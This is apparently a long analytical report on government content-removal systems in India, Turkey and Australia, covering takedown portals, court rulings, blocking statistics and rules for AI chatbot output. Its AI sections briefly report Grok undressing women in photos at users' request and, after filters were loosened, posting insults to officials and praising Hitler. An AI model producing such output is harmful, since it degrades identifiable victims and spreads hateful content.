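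An officer using this route gives the post's web address and the law the officer thinks it breaks, which can be any Indian statute. No committee reviews the notice beforehand, and nobody has to hear the author. Since November 2025, an amendment has limited the power to fairly senior officers (in the police, a deputy inspector general or above) and required a monthly review by a top civil servant. This is a real improvement, but the agency that wants a post removed still decides whether it is unlawful.

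On April 1, 2026, the Goa police's cybercrime department filed a one-page complaint against an Instagram account with more than 150,000 followers. The department accused the account of "posting objectionable/defaming content about prominent persons such as the Chief Minister of Goa" but cited no posts. The account is now unavailable in India, according to The Wire's *India Now Among Countries Where Facebook, Instagram Can Automatically Restrict Content*. A committee applying Section 69A would have had trouble justifying a block on insults to a state politician on grounds of national security or public order.

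### X Corp v. Union of India

X asked the Karnataka High Court to declare that only Section 69A allows officials to order blocking, and that Sahyog was therefore unlawful. Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed the case on September 24, 2025. His 351-page judgment calls the portal "an instrument of public good", a phrase highlighted in The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC's decision upholding Sahyog portal*.

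His first reason was that the constitution's free speech guarantee belongs to citizens, and X is an American company. He also held that *Shreya Singhal* no longer governed the question. That case dealt with rules from 2011, which the government replaced in 2021, and drew on *Reno v. ACLU*, a 1997 American internet case that he considered out of date. Finally, he thought Section 69A was too slow. He wrote that the content would already have done its damage by the time officials had gone through the section's "rigamarole of procedure".

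X's own conduct did not help its case. The judge noted that X's transparency report for August 2025 listed 31 pending complaints about child sexual exploitation and no action on any of them. An account named "Supreme Court of Karnataka" stayed up until someone mentioned it during the proceedings, and X then deleted it within minutes.

The point about citizenship is sound for X. But DIGIPUB, an association of 92 Indian digital news publishers, had joined the case on X's side and argued that its members were citizens whose work was disappearing without notice. SFLC.in complains that the judge never properly answered this argument.

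The ruling is weakest in its treatment of *Shreya Singhal*. The 2011 rules are gone, but Sections 69A and 79 and the 2009 blocking procedure have not changed since the Supreme Court decided that case in 2015, and a ministry should not be able to escape the Court's reading of a statute by rewriting the rules made under it. The government argues more persuasively that the Court mentioned government notifications alongside court orders. X replies that this can only mean notifications issued under Section 69A. The text of the 2015 judgment doesn't settle which reading is right.

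The government told the judge that only Section 69A lets officials issue binding blocking directions, so Sahyog merely passes on notices. Yet the judge called the notices "orders in consonance with the law" and scolded X for wanting to disobey them. X is free to ignore a notice and defend itself in court, but officials need a legal power to issue an order, and by the government's own account only Section 69A gives them that power.

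The government's lawyer assured the court that officials used this discretion only against unlawful information, but he gave as examples "defaming the Nation" and "showing the Nation in a poor state". Neither is a ground for blocking in Section 69A, and a news report on a famine or a bad hospital could fit the second description.

X, which had sued the government over its notices, appealed. To rebut the judge's finding that it meant to defy Indian law, X disclosed that it had complied with 26,641 of the 29,118 government removal requests it received between January and June 2025, or 91.49%, according to LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of 'Sahyog' portal takedown process before Karnataka HC*.

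On July 22, 2026, the Supreme Court stayed four cases about the portal while it considered the government's request to transfer them to the Supreme Court. Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal* lists them as the appeals by X and DIGIPUB in Karnataka and two cases in Bombay, one brought by the comedian Kunal Kamra. The Court asked for responses by August 10. Benwal (2026), in *Bombay High Court Gives Centre Till July 29 To Respond*, reports that Kamra had recently complained that the government had not replied to his petition, and that the Bombay judges had given it until July 29. The stay halted the cases a week before that deadline but left the portal running.

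### What Meta's 5.44 million items were

The numbers in circulation for India vary enormously, mostly because they count different things.

| Period | Number | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 111,185 | Items blocked under Section 79(3)(b), from the home ministry's annual report |
| January to June 2025 | 29,118 | Government requests to X |
| January to June 2025 | About 28,000 | Items Meta restricted in India |
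| July to December 2025 | 41,357 | Items Meta restricted in India |
| January to June 2026 | 5.44 million | Items Meta restricted in India |
| March to July 2026 | About 298,000 | Web addresses that officials sent to platforms |

The last row is the government's count, reported in Business Today's *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts* (2026). State authorities sent more than 82% of those addresses. The News Minute's *1 takedown order every 68 seconds* gives a different figure, 195,000 orders in five months, and attributes them all to the central government, which is hard to reconcile with the official breakdown.

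Meta restricted 194 times as many items in the first half of 2026 as it had a year earlier. It attributed most of the Indian restrictions to automation, not to a matching rise in individual orders, according to *Meta's content restrictions in India surge 131-Fold to 54.4 Lakh* (Zahra, 2026). Meta's *Content Restrictions Based on Local Law* covers only content that complies with the company's own rules but allegedly breaks a country's law. The totals now include content that Meta has to restrict automatically in a few countries, and the company told users to expect higher volumes for that reason. The material restricted in India included online gaming, AI-generated depictions of public figures, harassment, threats to India's sovereignty and posts stirring up hostility between religious communities.

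The automation comes from an amendment of February 2026. Large platforms were previously expected under Rule 4(4) to try to detect unlawful content with automated tools. They must now find and block anything "exactly identical" to material they have already removed under Rule 3(1)(d), so one notice can remove thousands of copies. Even if all 298,000 addresses had been on Meta's platforms, 5.44 million restrictions would average about 18 per address. This comparison is rough because the two periods only partly overlap, but it shows how a large total could come from far fewer notices.

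South Korea's filter covers only intimate videos, but this one can include any post that an authorised officer has had removed. It therefore spreads the effect of a mistaken notice, such as one about a joke, as efficiently as that of a correct notice about a scam.

Meta says its system blocks only "100% identical copies". The Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the main opposition party, disputes this. It sued Meta and the government in the Delhi High Court on November 25, 2026, over posts that Meta had restricted since late September, including birthday greetings, wedding invitations and tributes. All carried the name or picture of Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition. The filter may have been matching a photograph that once appeared in a removed post, but that is a guess. Meta has called the system an unprecedented technical effort that it is still refining. On December 3, Meta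 told the court that the party's official should have gone to its grievance officer first, according to Hindustan Times' *Youth Congress should approach grievance officer over Rahul Gandhi-related posts* (2026). The next hearing is on January 18.

Meta's *India* attributes over 22,000 of the 41,357 restrictions in late 2025, before the filter existed, to court orders about AI-generated content on local politicians. Local police submitted these orders to Meta. Directions from central agencies accounted for a little over 9,000 restrictions. Courts had therefore ordered more than half of the restrictions in that period, so Indian removals do not all originate with police officers using a web form.

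### Satirists, reporters and an impostor

This week's restrictions included a satirical post by Prashanth Rangaswamy, a film critic in Tamil Nadu, about a regional party's contradictory positions on a bill to redraw constituencies. X restricted the post within hours at the ministry's request and told him who had made the request. But Surya and Usmani report in *Blocked, never told why* that Raman Kumar, who posts political videos on Instagram, lost a video about women's quotas and could not find out who had objected or why.

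Meta tells users in most countries which authority requested a restriction, but it makes an exception for India, citing legal obligations and regulatory considerations. People whose posts the filter has caught see a notice that mentions only Meta's automated systems and the IT Rules, according to Alt News' *Meta bans posts by Indian Youth Congress, Aam Aadmi Party* (2026). The Wire reports that when Meta concludes a removal was wrong, it asks the government for permission to unblock the content rather than restoring it on its own. X reportedly refuses police notices about posts it considers lawful, but it does not publish comparable statistics, according to Newslaundry's *Takedown orders surge on Meta amid crackdown on posts mocking Modi* (2026), so outsiders cannot easily check.

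Journalists have had the same experience. The Environmental Reporting Collective, an international network of reporters, posted a video about land set aside for a data centre and got more than 2.5 million views in four days. Instagram then made it unavailable in India under Section 79(3)(b), and the group says nobody explained what was unlawful about it, according to *Video report on land earmarked for a data centre disappears from Instagram*. The video stayed up on YouTube. In late October 2026, Instagram took down clips of Supreme Court proceedings posted by LiveLaw, a legal news site that has since challenged Rule 4(4) in court. Sinha reports that Instagram also restricted the cartoonist Satish Acharya's account from September to October.

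The most prominent target was the "Cockroach Janata Party" (Cockroach People's Party), a satirical movement that began on Instagram after India's chief justice referred to unemployed young people as cockroaches in May 2026. Its account now has 24.8 million followers, more than any Indian political party's. According to Iyer (2026), in *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns*, Instagram cited a "legal request" when it made the account temporarily unavailable in India after the group held a protest on July 20. The education minister resigned five days after the protest, so the block did not stop the campaign. But few targets have tens of millions of followers, so most blocks are less likely to be noticed.

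Some notices may come from officials who lack the authority to send them. *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* (Singh, 2026) reports that the freelance journalist Sachin Gupta received two notices from X, one about a video of a Hindu activist announcing a ritual at an Islamic seminary and one about pilgrims blocking a highway. Police inspectors had issued both. Gupta says he called senior officers in the two districts and they knew nothing about the notices. An inspector ranks well below a deputy inspector general, so the notices broke the government's own rule unless a more senior officer elsewhere had authorised them.

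In autumn 2026, X passed on notices that appeared to come from the Delhi police and demanded action against the accounts of two digital rights groups, SFLC.in and the Internet Freedom Foundation. Both groups went to court. On November 6, X told the Delhi High Court that its investigation had found that an unidentified impostor sent the notices. X said it had reported the matter to the real police and promised to take no action against the accounts, according to webindia123's *Delhi HC disposes of IFF, SFLC pleas* (2026).

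The fake was discovered because X told its users about the notices, and those users happened to be organisations with many lawyers. A company that complied immediately and did not tell users who had sent the notices might never have found out. The episode also supports one of the government's arguments for Sahyog, since a notice sent through a portal with verified accounts should be harder to fake than an e-mail from a police station.

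### The government's case for speed

The government says that most removals over the last two years have concerned financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. In February 2026 it cut the removal deadline from 36 hours to three to act faster against unlawful content, according to News On AIR's *Govt debunks article claiming content blocks surged during Delhi protests* (2026). The argument for a shorter deadline is strong in fraud cases, because a fake investment advert featuring a familiar face can reach most of its victims within 36 hours.

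The same statement called it misleading to claim that Meta had automated its blocking to meet the deadline or that blocks had surged during the Delhi protests. Meta has since confirmed large-scale automatic restriction, but attributes this to the duty to block copies. Its published figures stop at the end of June, before the July protest, so they cannot show whether blocking surged then. SFLC.in looked at removals after the protests and found most were political, but people who run investment scams don't report their lost posts to digital rights groups, so its sample would lean towards politics whatever the real proportions. Both sides could be right, since most removals could concern crime while thousands of others concern politics.

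The 82% figure is also relevant here. Opposition parties govern some of India's states, so the national government is not behind every notice. A breakdown by subject and state would settle much of the argument, but the official count does not include one.

The three-hour deadline is a problem because it applies to every notice, whether it concerns a fraud or a cartoon. Akash Karmakar, a technology lawyer quoted by Digital Rights Monitor (2026), called it "practically impossible" for companies to comply and said the rule "assumes no application of mind". Meta reportedly responded by connecting its systems directly to Sahyog so that requests go through without an employee looking at them. A company with 36 hours could at least ask a lawyer about a doubtful notice. A separate, longer deadline for political speech would not harm fraud victims, provided that officers classified posts honestly.

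### From posts to AI models

India first tried to control what a chatbot says after a user asked Google's Gemini in February 2024 whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had called his policies fascist, but it was noticeably more guarded about Donald Trump. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for information technology, said the answer violated the IT Rules and several provisions of the criminal code. Google said it had worked quickly to fix the problem and that Gemini was not always reliable on politics.

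On March 1, weeks before a general election, the ministry sent platforms an advisory telling them to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any AI model that was unreliable or still being tested. They also had to label such a model's answers as possibly wrong and make sure it did not show bias or threaten the integrity of elections. After an outcry from start-ups, Chandrasekhar said the advisory was meant for large platforms. On March 15 the ministry replaced it with a version that kept the labeling requirement but dropped the need for permission.

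The original advisory required permission before the release of unreliable models, but it named no examiner, no standard for passing and no deadline for a decision. It therefore lacked almost all the safeguards that *Freedman* required of Maryland's film censors. Every language model is unreliable to some degree, so on a literal reading all of them would have needed permission. The IT Act also gives the ministry no power to license models. The advisory relied on companies' fear of losing their safe harbour, although it is doubtful that a law about users' content protects a company's own chatbot.

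The requirement to ask permission before launching a product lasted two weeks, while Sahyog has survived for two years. The two cases differ in several ways, but one likely reason is that companies had more money at stake with the permission requirement. It threatened a company's whole business in India, whereas a takedown notice concerns one user's post.

The next confrontation came in January 2026, when users were getting X's chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs and post the results publicly. The ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done about it, demanded a review of Grok's safeguards and warned that the company could lose its safe harbour. According to Indian officials, X then blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts. The company had been slow to act, and the harm to identifiable victims was clear without any judgment about political neutrality.

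The rules of February 2026 turned this kind of demand into a standing duty. They cover "synthetically generated information", meaning audio or visual material that a computer has made or altered so that it looks real and people could mistake it for an actual person or event. Routine editing, translation and teaching materials are exempt as long as they don't produce false records. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) sets out the main duties:

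- Companies that offer tools for making such material must use technical measures to stop users from creating anything unlawful. The examples include child abuse material, intimate images without consent, forged documents and deceptive portrayals of people or events.
- They must label lawful synthetic material prominently and embed a permanent identifier that nobody can strip out.
- Platforms with more than five million users in India must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and then check the answer.

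Platforms also now have two hours instead of 24 to act on certain urgent user complaints (Bar and Bench, 2026). A company can lose its safe harbour by leaving a clip up too long, but the rules make clear that it does not endanger that protection by removing synthetic content in line with them.

The first of these duties is an output rule because it bans certain content. For child abuse material and forged identity cards, a developer can train the model to refuse and add a filter, and this will affect few legitimate users. The ban on "deceptive portrayals" is harder to follow. A police officer may consider a realistic video of a politician saying something absurd deceptive even if its maker meant it as satire, and the image generator can't reliably predict how it will be treated. The easiest solution is to refuse all requests for realistic depictions of politicians.

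Officials have already treated political AI videos as unlawful. The Congress party posted two AI-generated clips of Modi with the industrialist Gautam Adani, and the Delhi police sent Meta notices about them. Meta found that the clips did not break its rules but restricted them in India because it could have lost its safe harbour by ignoring the notices, according to Digital Watch's *Meta restricts Congress AI videos in India*.

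In August 2026 the government reportedly asked Meta to have people review suspected deepfakes before removing them, and not to assume that videos from prominent verified accounts were fake. According to IANS's *Govt asks Meta to align content policies with Indian laws* (2026), the government's reason was to prevent mistaken removals. The request is sensible but hard to reconcile with the three-hour deadline the government had introduced six months earlier.

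The new definition covers only sound and images, so it excludes written answers like Gemini's. For that sort of output the ministry still relies on letters. On October 10, 2026, the day of a large protest in Delhi against the government's handling of elections, it wrote to Meta asking the company to ensure that its recommendation algorithms did not cause "disproportionate exposure of users to a single or limited set of narratives". In August the government had insisted that it was not seeking an overhaul of Meta's algorithms. The ministry did not identify an unlawful post in the letter. It asked Meta to change how its algorithms behaved so that users would see a different mix of political views, on a day when the protest was the dominant narrative.

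## Turkey: court approval at high volume

Unlike in Korea and India, where officials can get a post removed without involving a judge, in Turkey a judge has to approve many of the orders that concern politics. This requirement did not prevent a broad order on March 21, 2025, two days after police detained Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu. An Ankara judge blocked 146 X accounts at once, including accounts of student groups, feminist associations and trade unions. The order appears in *Sanctions under Article 8/A of Law No. 5651*, a chapter of the annual EngelliWeb report on Turkish blocking. The report is published by the Freedom of Expression Association (İFÖD), a Turkish rights group that campaigns and litigates against these orders.

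### Which orders need a judge

Law 5651, passed in 2007, divides the work between the telecoms regulator, BTK, and "criminal judgeships of peace", in which a single judge decides.

| Provision | Grounds | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Article 8 | A list of crimes, including child sexual abuse, obscenity, gambling, drugs and insults to Atatürk, the republic's founder | Almost always BTK alone |
| Article 8/A | Life and safety, national security, public order, crime prevention, public health | A judge, or BTK with a judge's approval afterwards |
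| Article 9 (until October 2024) | Reputation and other personal rights | A judge, at the request of the person concerned |
| Article 9/A | Privacy | BTK, with a judge's approval afterwards |

In an urgent case under Article 8/A, the presidency or a ministry asks BTK to act. Companies have had four hours to carry out BTK's order. BTK must send the order to a judge within 24 hours, and the judge has another 48 hours to rule. Prosecutors and the gendarmerie, which polices mostly rural areas, also apply to judges directly.

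Since November 1, 2026, social networks with more than ten million daily visits have had one hour to carry out urgent orders under Article 8/A, according to İFÖD's *Conclusion and General Assessment*. They must also stop users from reposting blocked content. A platform that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, a ban on advertising and a bandwidth cut of up to 90%, which would make a video service practically unusable.

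The government has also slowed platforms that weren't refusing an order. When police detained İmamoğlu, the government throttled social media and messaging apps in Istanbul for about 42 hours. OONI's *Throttling of Social Media in Türkiye During Protests* presents network measurements that support the reports. A company deciding whether to fight an order therefore knows that the government can carry out a threat to throttle its service.

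### Counting without official figures

BTK does not publish how many sites it blocks. The transport ministry has argued that the numbers could help people identify child abuse material, and that they make Turkey look bad because other countries don't publish theirs. The first argument would justify keeping a list of addresses secret, but a total does not reveal any address. In 2023 the Constitutional Court held that refusing a request for the statistics violated freedom of expression. BTK still hasn't handed them over, according to İFÖD's *Introduction*.

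İFÖD therefore makes its own count. Every day it scans about 290 million domain names and 46 million news articles to see which ones Turkish users can't reach. It also searches Lumen, a public database of removal demands, and collects notices from news sites, according to its *About the Freedom of Expression Association and the 2025 EngelliWeb Report*. The table uses the totals in its *Domain Names, URLs, News Articles and Content Blocked from Access in 2025*.

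| Who ordered the block | Domains in 2025 | Domains from 2006 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| BTK and its predecessor | 196,570 (84.6%) | 1,285,923 (85.4%) |
| Turkish Football Federation | 16,821 (7.2%) | 122,638 (8.1%) |
| Judges, prosecutors and courts | 1,156 (0.5%) | 48,676 (3.2%) |
| Other bodies | 17,894 (7.7%) | 48,247 (3.2%) |
| Total | 232,441 | 1,505,484 |

These are probably underestimates. For 2024, İFÖD found 314,843 blocked domains, while the journalist Ali Safa Korkut counted 740,624, according to the Turkish news site Bianet.

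BTK made about 540 blocking decisions a day in 2025, nearly all of them covering a single domain. Gambling sites made up 62% or 70% of the domains, depending on which of two İFÖD chapters is used. As in Korea, most of the caseload has little to do with public debate. But BTK applied the gambling category loosely enough to include a statistics site for players of the video game League of Legends.

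Judges have a much larger role in blocking news and social media. İFÖD has found 49,533 news items that judges blocked or removed under Article 9 between 2014 and 2024. It has also found 1,786 decisions under Article 8/A since 2015, covering 33,836 addresses. These include about 7,200 tweets, more than 4,800 X accounts and more than 2,700 YouTube videos.

### What the judges check

As written, Article 8/A comes closer to the *Freedman* safeguards than the Korean or Indian system does. The agency itself has to go to court, and the judge has to rule within days, whereas Choi Byung-sung waited months in Korea. But the Turkish judge usually hears only from the authority that wants the block, and when BTK has acted first, the content is already offline before the judge reviews the case.

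In 2019 the Constitutional Court told judges to use Article 8/A only where content is unlawful on its face and clearly threatens public order. İFÖD says that none of the 1,388 decisions from 2020 to 2025 applied this test. It could not obtain every order, so this finding is somewhat uncertain. However, the orders it read mostly repeated the statute's wording without explaining what danger the content posed.

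The gendarmerie's applications are stronger evidence of careless approval. İFÖD examined 70 decisions on these applications from 2020 and 123 from 2022. The gendarmerie had requested the blocks on grounds of national security and public order, mostly against betting sites, pornography, drug sales and alleged terrorist propaganda. In every case, the judge granted the block under Article 9, which covers personal rights. A judge who had considered the request carefully would probably not have approved it under a provision meant for people whose reputation had suffered.

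The left-wing news site Sendika.org tried to get around its blocks by adding a number to its address. Between April and August 2017, Ankara judges blocked 48 successive versions, from sendika14.org to sendika61.org, often within a day or two of each other. Different judgeships issued the orders in turn, for the same reasons. No judge in the series seems to have considered whether the original ban was lawful, though speed is understandable when a banned site keeps reappearing.

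Judges can review requests more carefully. In December 2025, a judge blocked Armut.com, a marketplace for local services, at the health ministry's request because of one advertisement for an unauthorised ambulance. The company objected, and five days later the same judgeship lifted the block, reasoning that it could have blocked only the advertisement. Another judge who received a request to block footage of a stabbing explained how the footage could harm children.

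The approval rate is unknown because İFÖD's scanners detect only what has been blocked, so its data cannot show how often judges refuse requests. The orders judges approve rarely contain the reasoning that the Constitutional Court demanded, though a judge may correct a mistake within days when a company with money at stake objects.

BTK has also blocked sites without the judicial approval the law required. The Constitutional Court struck down BTK's power to block foreign obscene sites on its own, effective February 2019. BTK obtained judges' approval until October 2019, then went back to blocking without it. In 2022 parliament restored the power and extended it to domestic sites.

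### Four rulings and what followed

The European Court of Human Rights first ruled on Law 5651 in *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012). Yıldırım published his academic work on Google Sites, a free hosting service. In 2009 a Turkish court wanted to block someone else's page there for insulting Atatürk. The telecoms authority said it could do this only by blocking all of Google Sites, so Yıldırım's page was blocked too. The European Court found a violation of freedom of expression, partly because the Turkish courts had not considered a narrower measure or the effect on other users.

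*Cengiz and Others v. Turkey* (2015) concerned Turkey's blocking of YouTube from 2008 to 2010 over videos about Atatürk. Three law academics sued as ordinary users. One was Yaman Akdeniz, who later co-founded İFÖD and co-writes its EngelliWeb reports. The European Court accepted that losing YouTube had affected their own right to receive and share information, and held that Law 5651 had not authorised blocking an entire site in this way.

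By then parliament had changed the law. Article 8/A, added in March 2015, makes blocking a single page the normal measure, in line with *Yıldırım*, but allows a block on the whole site where a narrower one is technically impossible or would not stop the violation. This gave the authorities the legal basis that the Court found missing in *Cengiz*. In February 2025, BTK blocked the shared domain of Netlify, a service that hosts other people's websites, citing illegal betting. Sites on that domain that had nothing to do with betting were blocked too, as Yıldırım's had been.

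The government used the new provision against Wikipedia in April 2017, when it objected to articles that linked Turkey to militant groups in Syria. Because Wikipedia encrypts its traffic, telecoms operators cannot see which article a reader opens, so they blocked the entire encyclopedia instead of just the disputed articles. An Ankara judge approved the block, and a second judge rejected an objection about a week later, saying only that there was nothing improper in the earlier decision. In December 2019 the Constitutional Court held that the block violated freedom of expression, and Wikipedia became available again in January 2020.

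The ruling restored Wikipedia but did not end blocks on whole platforms. Freedom House reports that BTK blocked Instagram for nine days in August 2024. The gaming platform Roblox, blocked the same year over alleged child exploitation, was inaccessible in Turkey for nearly two years. In 2023, the Constitutional Court held that Article 8/A itself was the source of the violations and asked parliament to rewrite it. Parliament has since shortened the deadline for complying with the article.

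The annulment of Article 9 had a larger effect. The article let politicians and businesspeople ask a judge to remove stories that damaged their reputation, and the judge decided without a hearing. The Constitutional Court struck it down in October 2023 but gave parliament time to replace it, so the annulment took effect only on October 10, 2024.

İFÖD argues that censorship then moved to other provisions. In September 2025, for example, an Istanbul judge used Article 8/A, which covers national security and public order, to block reports about an expensive wedding. The groom's father was Fahrettin Altun, who was President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's communications chief for years. News items blocked under Article 8/A rose from 127 in 2024 to 2,118 in 2025.

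But judges had also blocked or removed 5,740 news items under Article 9 in 2024, before it lapsed. Under the two provisions combined, they blocked or removed 5,867 items in 2024 and 2,118 in 2025, a fall of 64%. The real fall was smaller, because some applicants switched to the privacy provision or to civil courts, which blocked hundreds more addresses. Still, striking down a power appears to have reduced blocking more than telling judges to use it carefully did. Striking it down did much less for past cases. About 57% of the 503 violations the Constitutional Court found in a single judgment on Article 9 never led to a retrial.

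Turkish authorities ordered blocks on at least 4,947 X accounts between September and November 2026, including 2,810 in November alone, according to Bianet's *Turkey blocked more X accounts in the past three months* (2026). That is more than İFÖD had found under Article 8/A in the previous decade, although the new count also includes Article 8. The targets included journalists, LGBTI+ groups and people discussing a crisis in Turkish investment funds. The government cites public safety, and 21 rights groups have asked platforms to resist the orders, according to Associated Press' *Rights groups urge social media platforms to resist Turkish orders* (2026).

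The news site T24 renamed its blocked X account, which had 1.9 million followers, but the account was blocked again. The accounts of EngelliWeb and İFÖD became unavailable in Turkey in the first week of October, according to Samanyolu Haber's *Son iki ayda 2 bin 137 X hesabı engellendi* (2026). Readers in Turkey therefore need a VPN to see the country's main source of blocking statistics on X.

X usually complies with blocking orders, but sometimes also sues. In August 2026 it blocked the account of İmamoğlu's presidential campaign office while challenging the order in court, according to Reuters' *X says Turkish court ordered block of Istanbul Mayor Imamoglu's candidacy account* (2026).

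### Fifty posts by Grok

In July 2025, X's chatbot Grok began producing profanity about Erdoğan and Atatürk, along with insults to religious values. Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* reports that this happened after a temporary change to Grok's content filters removed restrictions on politically sensitive topics.

On July 9, an Ankara judge ordered 50 of Grok's posts blocked under Article 8/A. X deleted some and hid the rest from users in Turkey. The order did not cover the model, so people in Turkey could keep using the chatbot. BTK could have blocked the posts insulting Atatürk on its own, because that offense is on Article 8's list. Insulting the president or a religion is not on the list, which may explain why the authorities used Article 8/A, the broader public-order provision.

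Blocking 50 posts could not stop Grok from writing similar ones. The company did more to prevent new ones by restoring the filters, but Turkey was probably not its only reason. Grok had also been praising Adolf Hitler and repeating antisemitic tropes, as Reuters' *Turkey blocks X’s Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* notes, so the company was under pressure outside Turkey too.

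Prosecutors also opened a criminal investigation. The justice minister, Yılmaz Tunç, said that an AI has no legal personality and that responsibility lies with the people who deploy and manage it, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Turkey Launches World’s First Legal Probe into Elon Musk’s Grok AI Chatbot* (2025). This is a reasonable starting point, since someone must be responsible for a product that defames people, but it doesn't settle how much a developer must do to prevent an answer it did not write or foresee.

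Turkish judges blocked four Grok posts in February, five months before the July order that news reports called the country's first block on AI content. The four posts were about claims that a deputy minister's relative got a civil service job without taking the required exam. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* describes those four and eight more, the latest from August 2026. The others dealt with alleged stock manipulation, an academic appointment and fake diplomas. One order, from December 2025, also blocked 177 news reports on the same allegations, according to the center's *Grok-generated posts along with 177 news reports blocked by Turkish court*.

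These cases are more worrying than the one in July, because the posts were about possible misconduct by officials. Grok can also repeat a blocked story to anyone who asks, if it can find the information somewhere. An official who wants the story gone therefore has a reason to seek control over Grok's answers as well as the articles.

So far, Turkish judges have targeted Grok's posts and its account, whereas India's ministry demanded a review of the chatbot's safeguards. In September 2025 a court ordered a block on Grok's X account, which would have stopped Turkish users from calling on the chatbot in public threads. X did not carry out the order, although it had hidden hundreds of activists' and journalists' accounts that spring. It had more to lose this time because Grok is its own product.

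A draft law from late 2025 would apply directly to AI developers. ASY Legal's *Regulating AI Speech In Turkey* (2025) explains that the draft treats a user who prompts an AI to produce unlawful speech as the main offender, and provides for heavier penalties where the system's design or training helped. Developers would need controls against "hallucinations", false statements that a model invents, and would share responsibility with platforms for carrying out removal orders. A developer usually cannot delete a post from someone else's platform, but it can stop its model from giving the same answer again, so a removal order would work as a rule on the model's output.

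## Australia: a regulator whose orders can be appealed, now covering chatbots

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, doesn't need a judge's approval to order a platform to remove a post. The platform and the author can then ask a tribunal to decide the matter from scratch. Parliament set up the office in 2015 to protect children, and the Online Safety Act 2021 extended its powers to the abuse of adults. The office has since become one of the first regulators to enforce rules on what AI services may produce.

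### Four schemes, four tests

The Act's four schemes all normally give a platform 24 hours to obey a removal notice, but their legal tests differ greatly.

| Scheme | What eSafety must find | Does the victim have to complain to the platform first? |
|---|---|---|
| Child abuse, terrorist and similar material | The national Classification Board would refuse to rate it, or would rate it X 18+ | No |
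| Intimate images | Somebody shared an intimate image, real or faked, without the consent of the person shown | No |
| Bullying of a child | It was probably meant to affect a particular child, and would probably seriously threaten, intimidate, harass or humiliate that child | Yes |
| Abuse of an adult | It was probably intended to cause a particular adult serious harm, and is menacing, harassing or offensive | Yes |

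Serious harm includes psychological harm, but not ordinary distress, grief, fear or anger. Parliament set a higher threshold for adults than for children because it expected adults to be more resilient.

The original bill had no internal review. After a Senate committee received a submission complaining that authors would get no notice or hearing, Parliament added an internal review scheme alongside the right to go to the tribunal. The Administrative Review Tribunal's *Decision and Reasons for Decision* (2025) sensibly concludes from this history that eSafety may act quickly based on how a post looks, but that somebody must examine the evidence properly later if the author objects. In Australia the author has to go to court, rather than the censor as *Freedman* requires.

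### Six orders and 219 requests

eSafety rarely issues formal orders about adult abuse. The figures below come from its *LOG 183 Document Set* (2026), a release of internal documents.

| Adult abuse | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | July to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 3,263 | 3,642 | 2,666 |
| Valid complaints that met the legal test | 154 | 123 | 71 |
| Formal removal notices | 3 | 6 | 7 |
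| Service provider notifications | 1 | 44 | 57 |
| Informal requests | 382 | 219 | 5 |

A service provider notification is a formal statement to a company that abusive material is on its service. In an informal request, eSafety asks a company to check a post against the company's own terms of service. Since 2021–22, eSafety has made 1,423 informal requests about adult abuse and issued 22 removal notices, a ratio of about 65 to 1.

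Only 640 complaints met the legal test in that time. Unless many complaints led to several requests each, more than half of the requests must have concerned posts that eSafety had no power to order removed. Most requests stemmed from complaints by members of the public, but government departments or their staff made the complaints behind 80 of the 1,418 requests in the first four years, according to eSafety's *LOG 164 Document Set* (2026). Public servants do receive threats, so that number alone is not proof of political use.

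Companies seem to obey the formal notices. eSafety can formally warn a company that ignores one, and it has done so once for those 22 notices. It also claims a "high success rate" in dealing with serious harm online, but its statement gives no percentage and does not separate orders from requests.

Besides running the adult scheme, eSafety handles complaints about the bullying of children. It received 3,406 of these in 2024–25, 26% more than the year before, according to MLex's *Child cyberbullying complaints in Australia rise 26% in 2024–2025 financial year* (2025).

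### The Wakeley video

In April 2024, an attacker stabbed a bishop during a service in Wakeley, a suburb of Sydney, and footage of the attack spread online. eSafety ordered X to remove the footage under the scheme for terrorist and similar material. X blocked the posts in Australia, but people there could still see them with a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country. eSafety then asked the Federal Court to make X hide the posts worldwide.

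The regulator had a reasonable textual argument for worldwide removal. The Act treats material as removed only when no user in Australia can reach it, and a block doesn't meet that test if users can get around it with a VPN. But the Act requires a company to take only "all reasonable steps". In May 2024 Justice Geoffrey Kennett refused to extend a temporary order against X because he did not think worldwide removal was a reasonable step. Such an order would have let an Australian official decide what people in every other country could see, and he doubted that foreign courts would cooperate.

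The Turkish cases help explain the judge's concern. If an Australian regulator could order a video removed worldwide because Australians can use VPNs to get around a local block, a judge in Ankara could use the same argument to block Turkish student groups' accounts worldwide.

eSafety dropped the court case in June. Commissioner Julie Inman Grant, who had once worked for Twitter, said she welcomed a "thorough and independent merits review" of the notice by the tribunal, as reported in iTnews' *eSafety drops Federal Court action against X*. That review never took place. Both sides agreed to orders ending the tribunal case, and eSafety explained that it preferred to wait for a government review of the law than to test how the classification rules applied to this video. Kennett's decision concerned a temporary order, so no court has given a final ruling on worldwide removal. In practice, an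 Australian removal notice to a foreign platform now works as a blocking order.

### A post by "Billboard Chris"

In early 2024, Chris Elston, a Canadian activist who campaigns as "Billboard Chris", posted a link to a *Daily Mail* article about Teddy Cook, an Australian transgender man whom the World Health Organization had appointed to an advisory panel. Elston called Cook a woman and wrote that people "who belong in psychiatric wards" were writing guidelines for others who belonged there. Cook complained about the article and several posts, but only Elston's post led to a removal notice.

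The official who issued the order on March 22 had little more to go on than the post, the article and the complaint. The official reasoned that Elston had deliberately mocked Cook's identity, and that a man with 395,000 followers probably understood the harm he would cause. X blocked the post in Australia, and both X and Elston asked for a review.

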